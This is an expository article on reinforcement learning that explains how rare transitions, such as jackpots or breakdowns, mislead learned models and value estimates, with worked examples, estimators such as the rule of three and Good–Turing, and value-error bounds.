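# Rare Transitions in Reinforcement Learning: How They Mislead Learned Models and Distort Value Targets

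## Values, learned models and what counts as a rare event

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Some agents learn only how good each situation is. Others also fit a model of their environment to their experience and use it to predict the results of their actions. Both kinds depend on having seen the events that matter, but some of these are rare, such as a link failing in a computer network or a slot machine paying out a jackpot. An agent that has seen such an event once or never will usually get its probability wrong, and the error carries over into its estimate of every situation that can lead to the event.

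### Values and temporal-difference learning

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes a state s, such as a robot's position or the load on a network, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r and moves to a next state s′. The probability p(s′|s,a) of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

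The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onwards if it keeps to its policy:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | start in s ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less; with γ = 1 they count in full. Since everything after the first step is simply the value of the next state, values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ]

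The value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows, averaged over all possible outcomes. A next state with probability 0.01 contributes only a hundredth of its value to this average. That contribution is negligible unless the value is enormous, in which case it can dominate the average. The same reasoning applies to Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, which many algorithms use.

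An agent that does not know p cannot compute the sum. Temporal-difference (TD) learning puts a single observed step in its place. After moving from s to s′ with reward r, the agent forms the TD target

y = r + γV(s′)

which is a one-sample guess at the value of s, and then moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ y − V(s) ]

The bracketed term is the TD error, which is positive when the step turned out better than estimated and negative when it turned out worse. The target is itself an estimate, because it uses one sampled outcome instead of the average in the Bellman equation and the current estimate of V(s′) instead of the true value. Over enough visits, the estimates converge to the solution of the Bellman equation if α shrinks at a suitable rate and the outcomes occur in their true proportions.

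### Learned models, replay buffers and ensembles

A learned model is an estimate p̂(s′|s,a) of the transition probabilities, usually with an estimate of the rewards beside it, which the agent fits to its recorded experience. In a small problem it can be a table of counts. In a large one it is a neural network, and researchers then often call it a world model. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory writes the training objective as the negative log-likelihood

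L = − average of log p̂(s′|s,a) over the recorded transitions

which is low when the model gives high probability to whatever in fact happened. Probabilities have to sum to one, so any probability that the model keeps back for an outcome missing from the record makes its score worse.

Agents use such a model in three main ways. One is to generate imagined experience. The agent simulates trajectories in the model under its current policy and learns from them as it would from real ones. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990 did this, and so do the more recent Dreamer agents. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this background planning.

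The model can also improve TD targets. Buckman, Hafner and colleagues (2018), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion*, build on a method by Feinberg and colleagues in which the agent starts from the observed next state, runs the model forward for k further steps, adds up the predicted rewards r̂ and only then falls back on its value estimate for the state sₖ that it has reached:

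y = r + γr̂₁ + … + γᵏr̂ₖ + γᵏ⁺¹V(sₖ)

With k = 0 this is the ordinary TD target. A larger k makes the target depend more on the model and less on the value estimate, which helps only when the model is the more accurate of the two.

The remaining use of the model is to plan each action as it is needed. The agent searches through possible futures inside the model and takes the first action of the best one it finds. This is slow, but the 2024 overview points out that it lets the agent learn a model from data without rewards and later optimise any reward function it is given. According to the Shanghai team, it also means that the model's errors affect the agent's choice anew at every step. However the agent uses the model, if the model gives an event probability zero, the event will not appear in any imagined trajectory or search.

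The replay buffer stores past transitions (s, a, r, s′), from which the agent draws its training batches. In the simplest version, it draws them uniformly at random. The buffer lets the agent learn from each transition many times. It also limits what the agent can learn, because uniform batches reproduce the frequencies in the buffer, even if those differ from the frequencies in the world.

An ensemble is a set of models or value functions that the agent trains separately. Buckman and colleagues give each member its own random starting parameters and a different subset of each batch. The members are meant to agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere, so the variance of their predictions can serve as a measure of the agent's uncertainty.

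### Rare outcomes and rarely visited states

Rare outcomes and rarely visited states are easy to confuse. A rare outcome is a next state or reward that seldom follows a state and action the agent has tried often. For example, a delivery robot may have crossed the same bridge a thousand times and met black ice once. A rarely visited state is one with few samples in the data, whatever usually follows it. A side corridor that the robot almost never enters may still lead to the same storeroom every time.

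The two cases lead to different errors. On the bridge, the robot has plenty of data, and its model is right except for the probability of ice, which is zero or, if the robot happened to meet ice early on, far too high. A visit count doesn't reveal this error because the robot has crossed the bridge many times, and a few more crossings would teach it almost nothing about ice. In the corridor, the robot is uncertain about everything, including the rewards, the next states and the best action, and a neural network will fill the gap by extrapolating from places that look similar. A low visit count reveals this problem, and a few more visits may be enough to fix it. If the corridor always leads to the storeroom, the robot can learn that in one visit.

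Rare outcomes and rarely visited states often occur together. Frank's (2009) master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, describes an agent that learns to dispatch elevators. The agent collects a lot of data from normal operation and may soon handle it very well, but it encounters few breakdowns. A breakdown is a rare outcome of normal operation, so the agent rarely visits states with an elevator out of service. It can therefore misjudge both how often elevators fail and what to do once one has. But a rare outcome need not lead to a rarely visited state. For example, a machine might trip a fuse once in a thousand cycles and restart in its usual condition.

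### The definition by Frank, Mannor and Precup

Improbable things happen all the time without making any difference, so a useful definition needs more than a low probability. The one that fits the present problem best comes from Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in a conference paper also called *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*. They treat the environment as a mixture of normal and rare dynamics. In state s, with a small probability ε(s), something unusual happens and the next state comes from a distribution g. Otherwise it comes from the normal distribution f:

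p(s′|s,a) = ε(s) × g(s′|s) + [1 − ε(s)] × f(s′|s,a)

A set T of states is a "rare events state set" if it meets three conditions. First, the normal dynamics f never lead into T. Second, the rare dynamics g lead into T from at least one state. Third, under the policy in question, at least one state has a true value V(s) that differs greatly from V_f(s), its value if only the normal dynamics existed. A rare event is a transition into T.

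The definition requires a rare event to be both improbable, through the small ε, and important, through the last condition. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in simulation define rare events by probability alone, but they depart from that usage because they are not concerned with infrequent events that leave the value estimates unchanged. Their algorithm, REASA, makes a simulator produce the important rare events more often and corrects for the change in frequency. Later work has kept the importance requirement. *FIRE* (2022), a framework for coping with failures in edge computing, where processing takes place close to the users, requires that failures contribute substantially to the Q-value of at least one other state-action pair. There is less need to plan around failures that do not.

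The definition does not specify how large a difference must be to count as great, so what counts as rare depends on the scale of rewards in the task. It also depends on the policy, since a market crash greatly affects a policy that holds shares but hardly affects one that holds cash.

The action a appears in f but not in g, because Frank and colleagues had in mind events that the environment forces on the agent, such as a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. This may be too narrow, since it excludes rare events that depend on the action, such as a slot machine paying out after someone pulls the lever. To cover such cases, g must also depend on the action, but the test of importance, which compares the value with and without the event, can stay the same.

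Finally, the test concerns the average return, not the spread of returns. Frank's thesis repeats the three conditions but introduces them as a way to pick out events with a large effect on variance, and an event can have such an effect without meeting the conditions. For example, a rare event that gives a reward of +100 or −100 with equal probability makes individual returns vary widely but does not change the value, so it fits the thesis's description but fails the formal condition.

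### The running example

Take a state from which the episode always ends on the next step. With probability 0.01 the agent receives a reward of 100, and otherwise it receives 0. Nothing comes afterwards, so discounting plays no part, and the true value is

V(s) = 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1

In the mixture, ε is 0.01, g leads to an end state with a reward of 100, and f leads to an end state with a reward of 0. The starting state therefore has a value of 1, all of which comes from the rare event. If the reward were 0.1 instead of 100, the event would be just as rare, but the value would be 0.001, which would not matter in most tasks.

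*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) gives a reward of 1 on entry to the rare set and 0 on every other step, so the value of a state is the probability that the event will happen. The example uses a reward of 100 instead, so an error of 0.01 in the probability becomes an error of 1 in the value. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (2024) covers cases like this, where only unlikely exits from a region earn much reward, and cases where the process takes a very long time to leave the region at all.

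Suppose the TD estimate is already at the correct value of 1. On average, 99 visits out of 100 have a target of 0 and a TD error of −1, while the remaining visit has a target of 100 and an error of +99. The many small downward updates and the one large upward update cancel exactly on average, but if the large update never occurs, the estimate falls towards 0.

If the agent visits the state 50 times, the chance that it sees no event is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. The chance that it sees exactly one is 50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹, or about 30.6%.

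| Events in 50 visits | Chance | Average reward in the data (true value: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 0 |
| One | 30.6% | 2 |
| Two or more | 8.9% | 4 or more |

The most likely dataset is fifty zeros. The agent would see the same data if the prize did not exist, so it cannot tell from them whether the prize exists. The Shanghai team raises the same worry about physical systems, where safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a fixed training set. The next most likely dataset has 49 zeros and a single 100, which gives an estimated frequency of 0.02 and an estimated value of 2, twice the true value. With 50 visits, the average can only be a multiple of 2, so it can never equal the true value of 1.

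This agent's next reward is hard to predict for two reasons. One is outcome randomness, or aleatoric uncertainty: even someone who knew that the probability of a reward of 100 was exactly 0.01 could not tell whether the next episode would give a reward of 0 or 100. The other is model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about whether that probability is 0.01 or some other value, such as 0.03 or zero. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also lists stochasticity and uncertainty as separate challenges in learning a model. More data reduce only the model uncertainty. After 5,000 visits the agent would usually know the probability to within about 0.3 of a percentage point, but the next reward would be just as unpredictable. After fifty rewards of 0, the agent's data show no outcome randomness, yet it still has good reason to be unsure of its model.

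## Estimating the probability of a rare transition from few samples

The simplest learned model is a table of counts. For each state and action, the agent counts its visits, N(s,a), and the number of times each next state followed, N(s,a,s′), and divides:

p̂(s′|s,a) = N(s,a,s′) / N(s,a)

This table gives the recorded transitions a higher likelihood than any other table, so training on the negative log-likelihood also produces it when nothing else constrains the model. *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004) treats the number of visits to each state as fixed. Under that assumption the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the datasets the agent might have collected equals the true probability. But the agent has only one dataset, and when the outcome is rare, the estimate from that dataset may be very different from the average.

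### How many visits an accurate estimate needs

Each visit produces the event with probability p, so the number of events in n visits follows a binomial distribution with mean np and variance np(1 − p). Dividing by n gives p̂ a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. As a fraction of p it is

relative standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n] / p = √[(1 − p)/(np)]

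For small p, the relative standard error of the estimated probability is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of events in n visits. The accuracy therefore depends on the expected number of events, not on the number of visits alone. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 events.

| True probability | Relative standard error after 50 visits | Visits needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 100 |
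| 0.1 | 42% | 900 |
| 0.01 (running example) | 141% | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 447% | 99,900 |

The absolute error, unlike the relative error, is smaller for rare outcomes. After 50 visits, the standard error is 0.07 for an outcome with probability 0.5 but only 0.014 for the event in the running example. Errors on rare outcomes therefore add little to a model's average absolute error, and a test that uses this score will mostly miss them. The relative error matters when the outcome carries a large reward, because the reward multiplies the error in the estimated probability and so produces an error in value.

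### Unbiased on average, wrong in each dataset

In the 60.5% of datasets without an event, the estimate is 0. For the rest, Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, give the mean of the estimate:

E[p̂ | at least one event] = p / [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

In the running example this is 0.01/0.395, or about 0.025, which is 2.5 times the true probability. The estimate is unbiased only because the zeros and the overestimates cancel (0.605 × 0 + 0.395 × 0.025 ≈ 0.01). An agent with a thousand such states would estimate the prize's probability as zero in about 605 of them and greatly overestimate it in about 395. The average over all thousand would be about right, but the agent's choice in each state depends on the estimate for that state.

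The factor of 2.5 is 1 divided by the chance of seeing the event at least once, so the overestimate grows as the event gets rarer. An event with probability 0.0001 appears in one in 200 datasets of this size, but in those the estimate is at least 0.02, which is 200 times the true probability.

The usual estimate of the error also fails. The standard error depends on the unknown p, and the natural substitute is p̂. If none of the 50 samples contains the event, this gives √(0 × 1/50) = 0. The agent would then attach no uncertainty to its estimate, despite having no observations of the event.

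### What fifty zeros establish

Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem, and they have studied it mostly in medicine, where a surgeon may want to know the risk of a complication that has not happened yet. If the event has probability p, then n visits pass without it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the exact 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

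If the true probability were any higher, fewer than one agent in twenty would see fifty zeros. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n, or 0.06 here. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients.

After fifty zeros, the agent can conclude little more than that the prize is probably not common. Any state value from 0 to 5.8 is still compatible with the data. The agent would need 299 visits without a prize to bring the upper limit on the prize's probability below 0.01.

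The upper limit is easy to mistake for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast medium for medical imaging that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old medium causes 15 per 10,000. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new medium, twelve times the old risk, while the observed frequency is zero. Neither number is a sensible basis for choosing between the two products.

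Their other example is Smith's newborn daughter, the first child to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The estimated chance that she has the disorder is 1.8% if the false-positive rate is set to the rule-of-three limit, 100% if it is set to the observed rate of zero, and 5.3% if it is based on both expert opinion and the data. The limit was meant to be cautious, but it made the disorder look less likely than it was. Likewise, an agent that used 0.058 in its model would be cautious if the event were a crash, but far too optimistic if it were a jackpot. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when a calculation combines several such limits, as a plan with many steps would.

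### Adding fictitious counts

A more useful estimate would lie somewhere between 0 and the upper limit. One very old method is to add a constant to every count before dividing, which Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, trace back to Laplace. With a constant of one and K possible outcomes, the estimate is

p̂ = [N(s,a,s′) + 1] / [N(s,a) + K]

The running example has two outcomes, so after fifty zeros, add-one smoothing estimates the probability of the prize as 1/52, or 0.019, nearly double the true value. If one of the fifty samples is a prize, the estimate is 2/52, almost four times the true value. Add-one smoothing has a root-mean-square error of 0.023 here, compared with 0.014 for plain counting, but it never assigns a listed outcome zero probability.

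In Bayesian terms, adding one to each count amounts to starting from a uniform prior, under which every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The agent can then keep the whole posterior distribution instead of a single number. Mannor and colleagues give a formula for the variance of this distribution, which puts the standard deviation after fifty zeros at 0.019, as large as the estimate itself. This describes what the agent knows much better than a standard error of zero.

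But the estimate depends heavily on the constant. Adding 0.5 to each count gives 0.0098, which is almost right by luck, and adding 0.1 gives 0.002. Statisticians have defended several such constants as "noninformative", but Winkler and colleagues show that they give very different estimates when the event has never occurred. Adding the same constant to both counts implies a prior that puts half its probability on values of p above 0.5, which few people would believe of a jackpot. Gale and Sampson, in *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, dismiss adding small constants as unprincipled. That seems too harsh, since a constant is principled if the prior behind it is credible.

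Winkler and colleagues recommend using a prior that reflects what people believe. Suppose a designer knows that similar machines pay out about once in 100 pulls, and gives that knowledge as much weight as 100 observed pulls of this machine. After fifty pulls without a payout, the estimate is (0 + 1)/(50 + 100), or 0.0067. This is close to the true probability because the designer's belief was close to it, and the data changed the estimate only modestly.

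With many possible next states, the usual choice is a Dirichlet prior, which gives each state its own fictitious count. *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (2011) uses one count per transition in some of its test worlds. This is the right choice there because those worlds' transition probabilities are drawn from the matching prior. Most environments are sparser. Suppose there are 1,000 possible next states and all 50 visits led to the same one. With one fictitious count each, the 999 unseen states together receive 999/1,050 of the probability, or about 95%. Reducing each count to 0.001 lowers that total to a reasonable 2%, but each unseen state then gets only 0.00002. If one of them is the jackpot, with a true probability of 0.01, the model underestimates it by a factor of 500.

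*Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999) reduces the first of these problems with a sparse-multinomial prior, developed by Friedman and Singer, that treats the set of feasible next states as unknown. If many states were feasible, 50 visits would probably have reached more than one of them, so 50 identical outcomes are strong evidence that the set is small. The model reserves some probability for "novel" outcomes and divides it equally among the unseen states. If each feasible state has a prior count of one, and every set size from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely beforehand, the total probability of a novel outcome after those 50 visits is about 0.0008. This estimate is sensible in a mostly deterministic world, but it is twelve times too low for the running example.

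### Good–Turing estimation

The methods so far get the probability of the unseen from an assumption. Good–Turing estimation gets it from the data, using outcomes that have occurred exactly once:

estimated probability of all unseen outcomes = (number of outcomes seen once) / n

If a robot pushes a box 50 times, and the box lands in its usual place 45 times and in five other places once each, the estimated chance that the next push will send it somewhere new is 5/50, or 10%. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains this estimate as a leave-one-out test, which removes each push in turn and checks whether its result appears among the other 49. A result is missing only if it occurred once, so the share of pushes with missing results estimates the chance that another push would produce a new result. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes an earlier use of the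 same idea in ecology, where counts of rarely seen species gave information about species that nobody had seen.

The method works on average in the running example too. The expected estimate is 0.0061 and the expected probability of unseen outcomes is 0.0060. Yet it fails in both of the most likely datasets:

| Events in 50 visits | Outcomes seen once | Good–Turing estimate for unseen outcomes | True probability of unseen outcomes |
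|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| One | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |

Good–Turing needs many different rare outcomes, so that the ones the agent has seen can stand in for the ones it hasn't. If the prize is the only rare outcome, the data contain no sign of it until it appears, and then nothing is left to discover. Ohannessian and Dahleh (2010) find that Good–Turing suits heavy-tailed distributions, such as the words of a language, but that for some other distributions an estimator that ignores the data can do as well. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, put Good–Turing's worst-case squared error between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n, which means a typical error of 0.11 at n = 50. Better estimators exist, but the gains are modest. Lee and Böhme searched for them with a genetic algorithm and reduced the mean squared error to about 80% of Good–Turing's.

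The formula also assumes independent draws. In a Markov decision process, repeated outcomes of the same state and action are independent, but the successive states of a trajectory are not. Pananjady and colleagues give the example of a process that usually stays in its current state. Most states it reaches then appear several times in a row, so few appear exactly once, and the estimate stays low even if the unvisited states hold three quarters of the probability. To correct this, they leave out a window of neighbouring steps along with the step being tested.

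Even if the agent correctly estimates the total probability of unseen outcomes, it still doesn't know what those outcomes are. Dearden and colleagues assume that all possible states and rewards are listed in advance, and fictitious counts need such a list too. Smoothing can't add a reward of 100 that is missing from the list. Good–Turing needs no list, but the agent must still assign a reward to unseen outcomes. If it uses the average of the rewards it has seen, which is 0 here, its estimate of the state's value remains 0 however much probability it has set aside. All these methods work best when unseen outcomes resemble seen ones, which is usually not the case for the rare events that matter most.

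### Which data collection biases the estimate

Agents visit some states and try some actions more often than others. In a table of counts, this does not in itself distort the estimated probabilities, because the agent divides the count of each outcome by the number of times it took that action in that state. If it pulls one lever ten times as often as another, it learns more about the first, but each pull of either lever still produces a prize at that lever's true rate. A neural network shares parameters between states, so the balance of the data can affect its estimates.

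A subtler problem arises when past outcomes affect how many further visits the agent makes. Suppose the agent makes 50 visits and then 50 more only if it has seen the event. Each visit is still a fair draw, but the mean of the final estimate is 0.0070 instead of 0.01, because unlucky early samples never get corrected. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that sample means come out too low under a broad class of such rules. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give the general formula for a given lever:

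bias = −Cov(p̂, N) / E[N]

where N is the final number of visits. If high estimates lead to more visits, the covariance is positive and the bias negative. If the agent instead stops as soon as it wins, high estimates go with few visits and the bias is positive. In the running example the mean estimate would be p ln(1/p)/(1 − p), or about 0.047, nearly five times the truth.

Shin and colleagues also show that picking the lever with the best record biases its estimate upwards. With ten identical levers and 50 pulls of each, there is a 99% chance that at least one has paid out, which gives the best-looking lever an estimated probability of at least 0.02.

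These biases shrink if the agent keeps returning to every lever. Selecting samples by their outcome causes an error that more data cannot remove. If the agent stores each event with probability k₁ and each non-event with probability k₀, the frequency of events in its records tends towards

k₁p / [k₁p + k₀(1 − p)]

An agent that stores every prize but only a tenth of the zero rewards to save memory will end up with an estimate of 0.092, about nine times the true value. An agent that loses half its records of the event, perhaps because the event is a crash that damages the log, will estimate 0.005. If a cleaning routine deletes rewards above 50 as sensor faults, the estimate will be 0 even after a million visits.

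If k₁ and k₀ are known and nonzero, the agent can correct for the selection by weighting each stored event by 1/k₁ and each stored non-event by 1/k₀. Frank and colleagues correct their simulated data in the same way, weighting each event by its true probability divided by its simulated probability, which requires knowing the true probability beforehand. Prioritized replay can need a similar correction because it draws some stored transitions more often than others.

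## How a small probability error becomes a large value error

In the running example, an agent that has seen fifty zeros estimates the probability of the prize as 0 instead of 0.01. This probability error is small, but the value error it causes also depends on how much the prize is worth and how often the agent returns to the state. The Bellman equation gives the exact relation.

### The value-error identity

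Under a fixed policy, the transition probabilities form a matrix P, in which row s and column s′ hold the probability that s′ follows s. If V is the list of all state values and R the list of expected rewards, the Bellman equation becomes V = R + γPV. A model with the right rewards but estimated probabilities P̂ has values V̂ that satisfy V̂ = R + γP̂V̂. Subtracting the first equation from the second, and then adding and subtracting γP̂V, gives

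V̂ − V = γP̂(V̂ − V) + γ(P̂ − P)V

The unknown error V̂ − V appears on both sides. Collecting it on the left and solving gives

V̂ − V = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P̂ − P)V

where I is the identity matrix. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, prove the same identity for the values of state-action pairs.

The factor (P̂ − P)V gives the local error in each state, which is the average value of the next state under the model minus the average under the true probabilities. The inverse matrix equals I + γP̂ + γ²P̂² + …, and its entry in row s and column x is the expected discounted number of visits to x under the model, starting from s. The value error in s is therefore the sum of all local errors, each multiplied by the discounted number of visits to the state where it occurs. The effect of a probability error is proportional to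 the value of the next states it concerns and to how often the agent visits the state where it occurs.

The running example pays its reward on the transition itself, so a wrong probability also distorts the expected immediate reward. The same algebra then applies to the whole TD target:

V̂ − V = (I − γP̂)⁻¹d, where d(s) = Σₛ′ [p̂(s′|s) − p(s′|s)] × [r(s,s′) + γV(s′)]

After fifty zeros, d is (0 − 0.01) × 100 = −1. The episode ends after one step, so this error counts once and the agent's value estimate is too low by 1.

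### Right on 99% of steps

Now suppose that the episode continues and the agent returns to the same state after every step, with a discount factor of 0.99. The expected reward is still 1 per step, so the true value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A model without the prize gives a value of 0, an error of −100. The identity gives the same result, since the local error is −1 and the discounted number of visits is 100.

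This model predicts the correct reward on 99% of steps, and no other fixed guess would be right more often, but its value estimate is off by 100%. The longer horizon multiplies both the absolute error and the true value by 100, so the relative error is the same 100% as in the one-step version.

A much larger probability error can be harmless. Suppose a robot leaves a room by one of two doors, which lead to equally valuable corridors. Its model gives the doors probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, when both are actually 0.5. 30% of the probability is in the wrong place, but the local value error is zero because the two differences cancel. This is why some researchers train models on value instead of likelihood.

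The agent cannot use the identity to correct itself, because the formula contains P, the true transition probabilities, which the agent does not know. Agarwal and colleagues also derive a second form, which uses the model's values and the true visit counts instead of the true values and the model's visit counts, but it also contains P. In practice, researchers use the identity to derive bounds.

### The simulation lemma

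The worst-case bound replaces each part of the identity by the largest value it could take. The discounted visit counts from any state sum to 1/(1 − γ). If all rewards lie between 0 and r_max, every TD target computed from true values lies between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ). Let ε be the largest share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place in any state. Then no value can be wrong by more than

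ε × r_max / (1 − γ)²

Researchers call this kind of bound a simulation lemma. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from how often the agent can encounter the error, and the other comes from how much a single transition can change the agent's future return. With γ = 0.99, the two factors multiply ε × r_max by 10,000.

In the continuing example, ε is 0.01 and r_max is 100, so the bound is 10,000, while the actual error is 100. The bound is so high because it must also cover transitions with permanent consequences, and the prize has none. Suppose the agent instead moved, with probability 0.01 per step, to a state that gave a reward of 100 on entry and on every step afterward. The starting state would be worth 5,025, but its value under a model without that transition would be 0, an error of about half the bound. The simulation lemma's bound is therefore very loose for an isolated jackpot but reasonably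 close for a rare event that changes all later rewards.

Sample-size guarantees have a related weakness because they usually limit the absolute error. According to Agarwal and colleagues, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, about 1/[(1 − γ)³ × tolerance²] visits to each state and action are enough to estimate all optimal values within a given tolerance, ignoring constants and logarithms, and no method can do better on the hardest problems. They prove that planning with a table of counts needs about the same number of visits to find a policy whose value is within that tolerance of optimal, even when that is too few to estimate the transition probabilities accurately as a whole.

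This is less reassuring when rewards are rare. If the prize in the continuing example is rescaled to 1, the true value of the state is also 1, so a policy that ignored the prize would still be within a tolerance of 1. A tolerance of 0.1 would rule out such a policy, but the formula then requires about 100 million visits. Simple counting reaches a relative error of 10% in this example after 9,900 visits.

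### Bounds that depend on the problem

A more useful bound would be tight for easy problems and loose only for hard ones. Pananjady and Wainwright (2019), in *Instance-dependent ℓ∞-bounds for policy evaluation in tabular reinforcement learning*, derive one for the plug-in estimate, which is the value that results from fitting a table of counts and solving the Bellman equation with it. They assume a simulator that supplies N samples from every state. With noiseless rewards, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the largest value error is at most about

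γ × max[(I − γP)⁻¹σ] / √N + γ × span / [(1 − γ)N]

Here σ(s) is the standard deviation of the next state's value, and the span is the difference between the highest and lowest state values. The first term is the ordinary sampling error, accumulated over visits. The second term exceeds the first when the agent rarely reaches a state with an extreme value.

In the running example, if we treat the prize as a state worth 100 and ignore discounting, σ is 100 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or 9.95, and the span is 100. With 50 samples, the first term is 1.4 and the second is 2. The first term becomes the larger one after about 100 samples, by which point the agent will have seen one prize on average.

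Pananjady and Wainwright also give a version that the agent can compute from its data, using the observed standard deviation instead of the true one. After fifty zeros, the observed standard deviation is 0 and the first term vanishes. The second term remains because the simulator has also supplied samples from the prize state, which show that a state worth 100 exists. An agent that learns only from its own experience would have no such samples, so its observed span would also be 0 and the formula would wrongly give an error of 0. The theorem also requires a sample size of at least the order of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 for a discount factor of 0.99, although they suspect that noiseless rewards require less.

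Pananjady and Wainwright prove that the span term cannot in general be removed from the error bound for the plug-in estimate, and they propose a different estimator that avoids it. It splits the samples into K groups, averages the next state's value within each group and takes the median of the averages. This prevents one lucky prize from inflating the estimate, but in the running example it does so by ignoring the prize. A group needs at least 69 samples to have a better than even chance of containing a prize. With 20 groups, as in one of their simulations, the median will usually be 0 until the agent has made about 1,400 visits. The estimator has a better worst-case guarantee, but that is of little use to an agent that needs to detect whether a prize exists.

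### Why unbiased probabilities give biased values

Even if the estimated probabilities are right on average, the values computed from them may not be. Consider a machine that earns a reward of 1 per step and breaks down for good with probability 0.01 after each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its true value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or 50.3. An agent that has watched 50 steps and counted the breakdowns will arrive at one of these estimates:

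| Breakdowns in 50 steps | Chance | Estimated value (true value: 50.3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 100 |
| One | 30.6% | 33.6 |
| Two | 7.6% | 20.2 |
| Three or more | 1.4% | 14.4 or less |

The estimated breakdown probability averages exactly 0.01 over all datasets, but the estimated value averages 72.5, 44% too high. The value is one divided by a small number, so underestimating that number raises the value by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. With many states, the matrix inverse (I − γP̂)⁻¹ has the same effect. The continuing prize example does not have this bias, because the wrong probability changes only the reward and not how long the agent collects it.

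Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, extend their paper of 2004 and work out the size of this effect. They write the estimated matrix as P + ΔP and expand the inverse in powers of ΔP:

(I − γP̂)⁻¹ = X + γXΔPX + γ²XΔPXΔPX + …, where X = (I − γP)⁻¹

The term with one ΔP averages to zero because the estimates are unbiased, but the term with two does not, because squared errors are positive. Mannor and colleagues keep only the terms up to second order. When the agent also estimates rewards, the reward errors can be correlated with the probability errors, which adds another bias of the same order.

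The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N and the standard deviation in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to the least-sampled state and action that the policy uses. With enough data, the standard deviation is therefore much larger than the bias, and Mannor and colleagues concluded in 2004 that removing the bias is not useful. But for the machine, with 50 observed steps, the bias is 22 and the standard deviation is 34, so the bias is too large to ignore.

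Given the true probabilities, the approximation does well even here, predicting a bias of 25 and a standard deviation of 35. But the agent has to use its own estimates, and if it has seen no breakdown, both formulas return 0. In six datasets out of ten, it would report a value of 100, about twice the true value, with no uncertainty. Mannor and colleagues treat every transition missing from the data as impossible, and acknowledge that this introduces a bias their formulas leave out.

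### The mail-order catalogue test

Mannor and colleagues tested the approximation on records from a firm that sells women's clothing by catalogue. On each mailing date, the firm decides which customers to send a catalogue. The data covered 1.72 million customers and 164 million observations. Each customer's state combined three measures (how recently they had bought, how often, and how expensive their purchases were), each with four levels, giving 64 states.

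In their 2007 paper, Mannor and colleagues divide the data into 250 subsamples of about 657,000 observations and fit a model to each. With a discount factor of 0.98 per mailing period, the average value of a customer under the firm's existing policy was $28.54 in the full data. The 250 estimates averaged $28.65, so there was hardly any bias, but their standard deviation was $0.97, and the middle 95% ranged from $26.59 to $30.49. The researchers distinguish this variation, which comes from model uncertainty, from the randomness in individual customers' outcomes, which averages out over a large customer base.

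The predicted standard deviations were accurate. The full-data value lay within one predicted standard deviation in 68.8% of subsamples and within two in 95.5%, close to the 68% and 95% expected for a normal distribution. At a discount factor of 0.996, these figures fell to 63.0% and 92.2%, as expected if the neglected higher-order terms grow with the horizon.

Mannor and colleagues found a larger bias when they used the model to choose a new policy. The cause is the same as for the lever with the best record. With 1% of the data, about 1.6 million observations, the chosen policy's value was higher in the model used to choose it than in separate validation data, by an average of 6.3% of the true optimum. Validation data corrects the estimated value, but the agent still has a worse policy than the best one.

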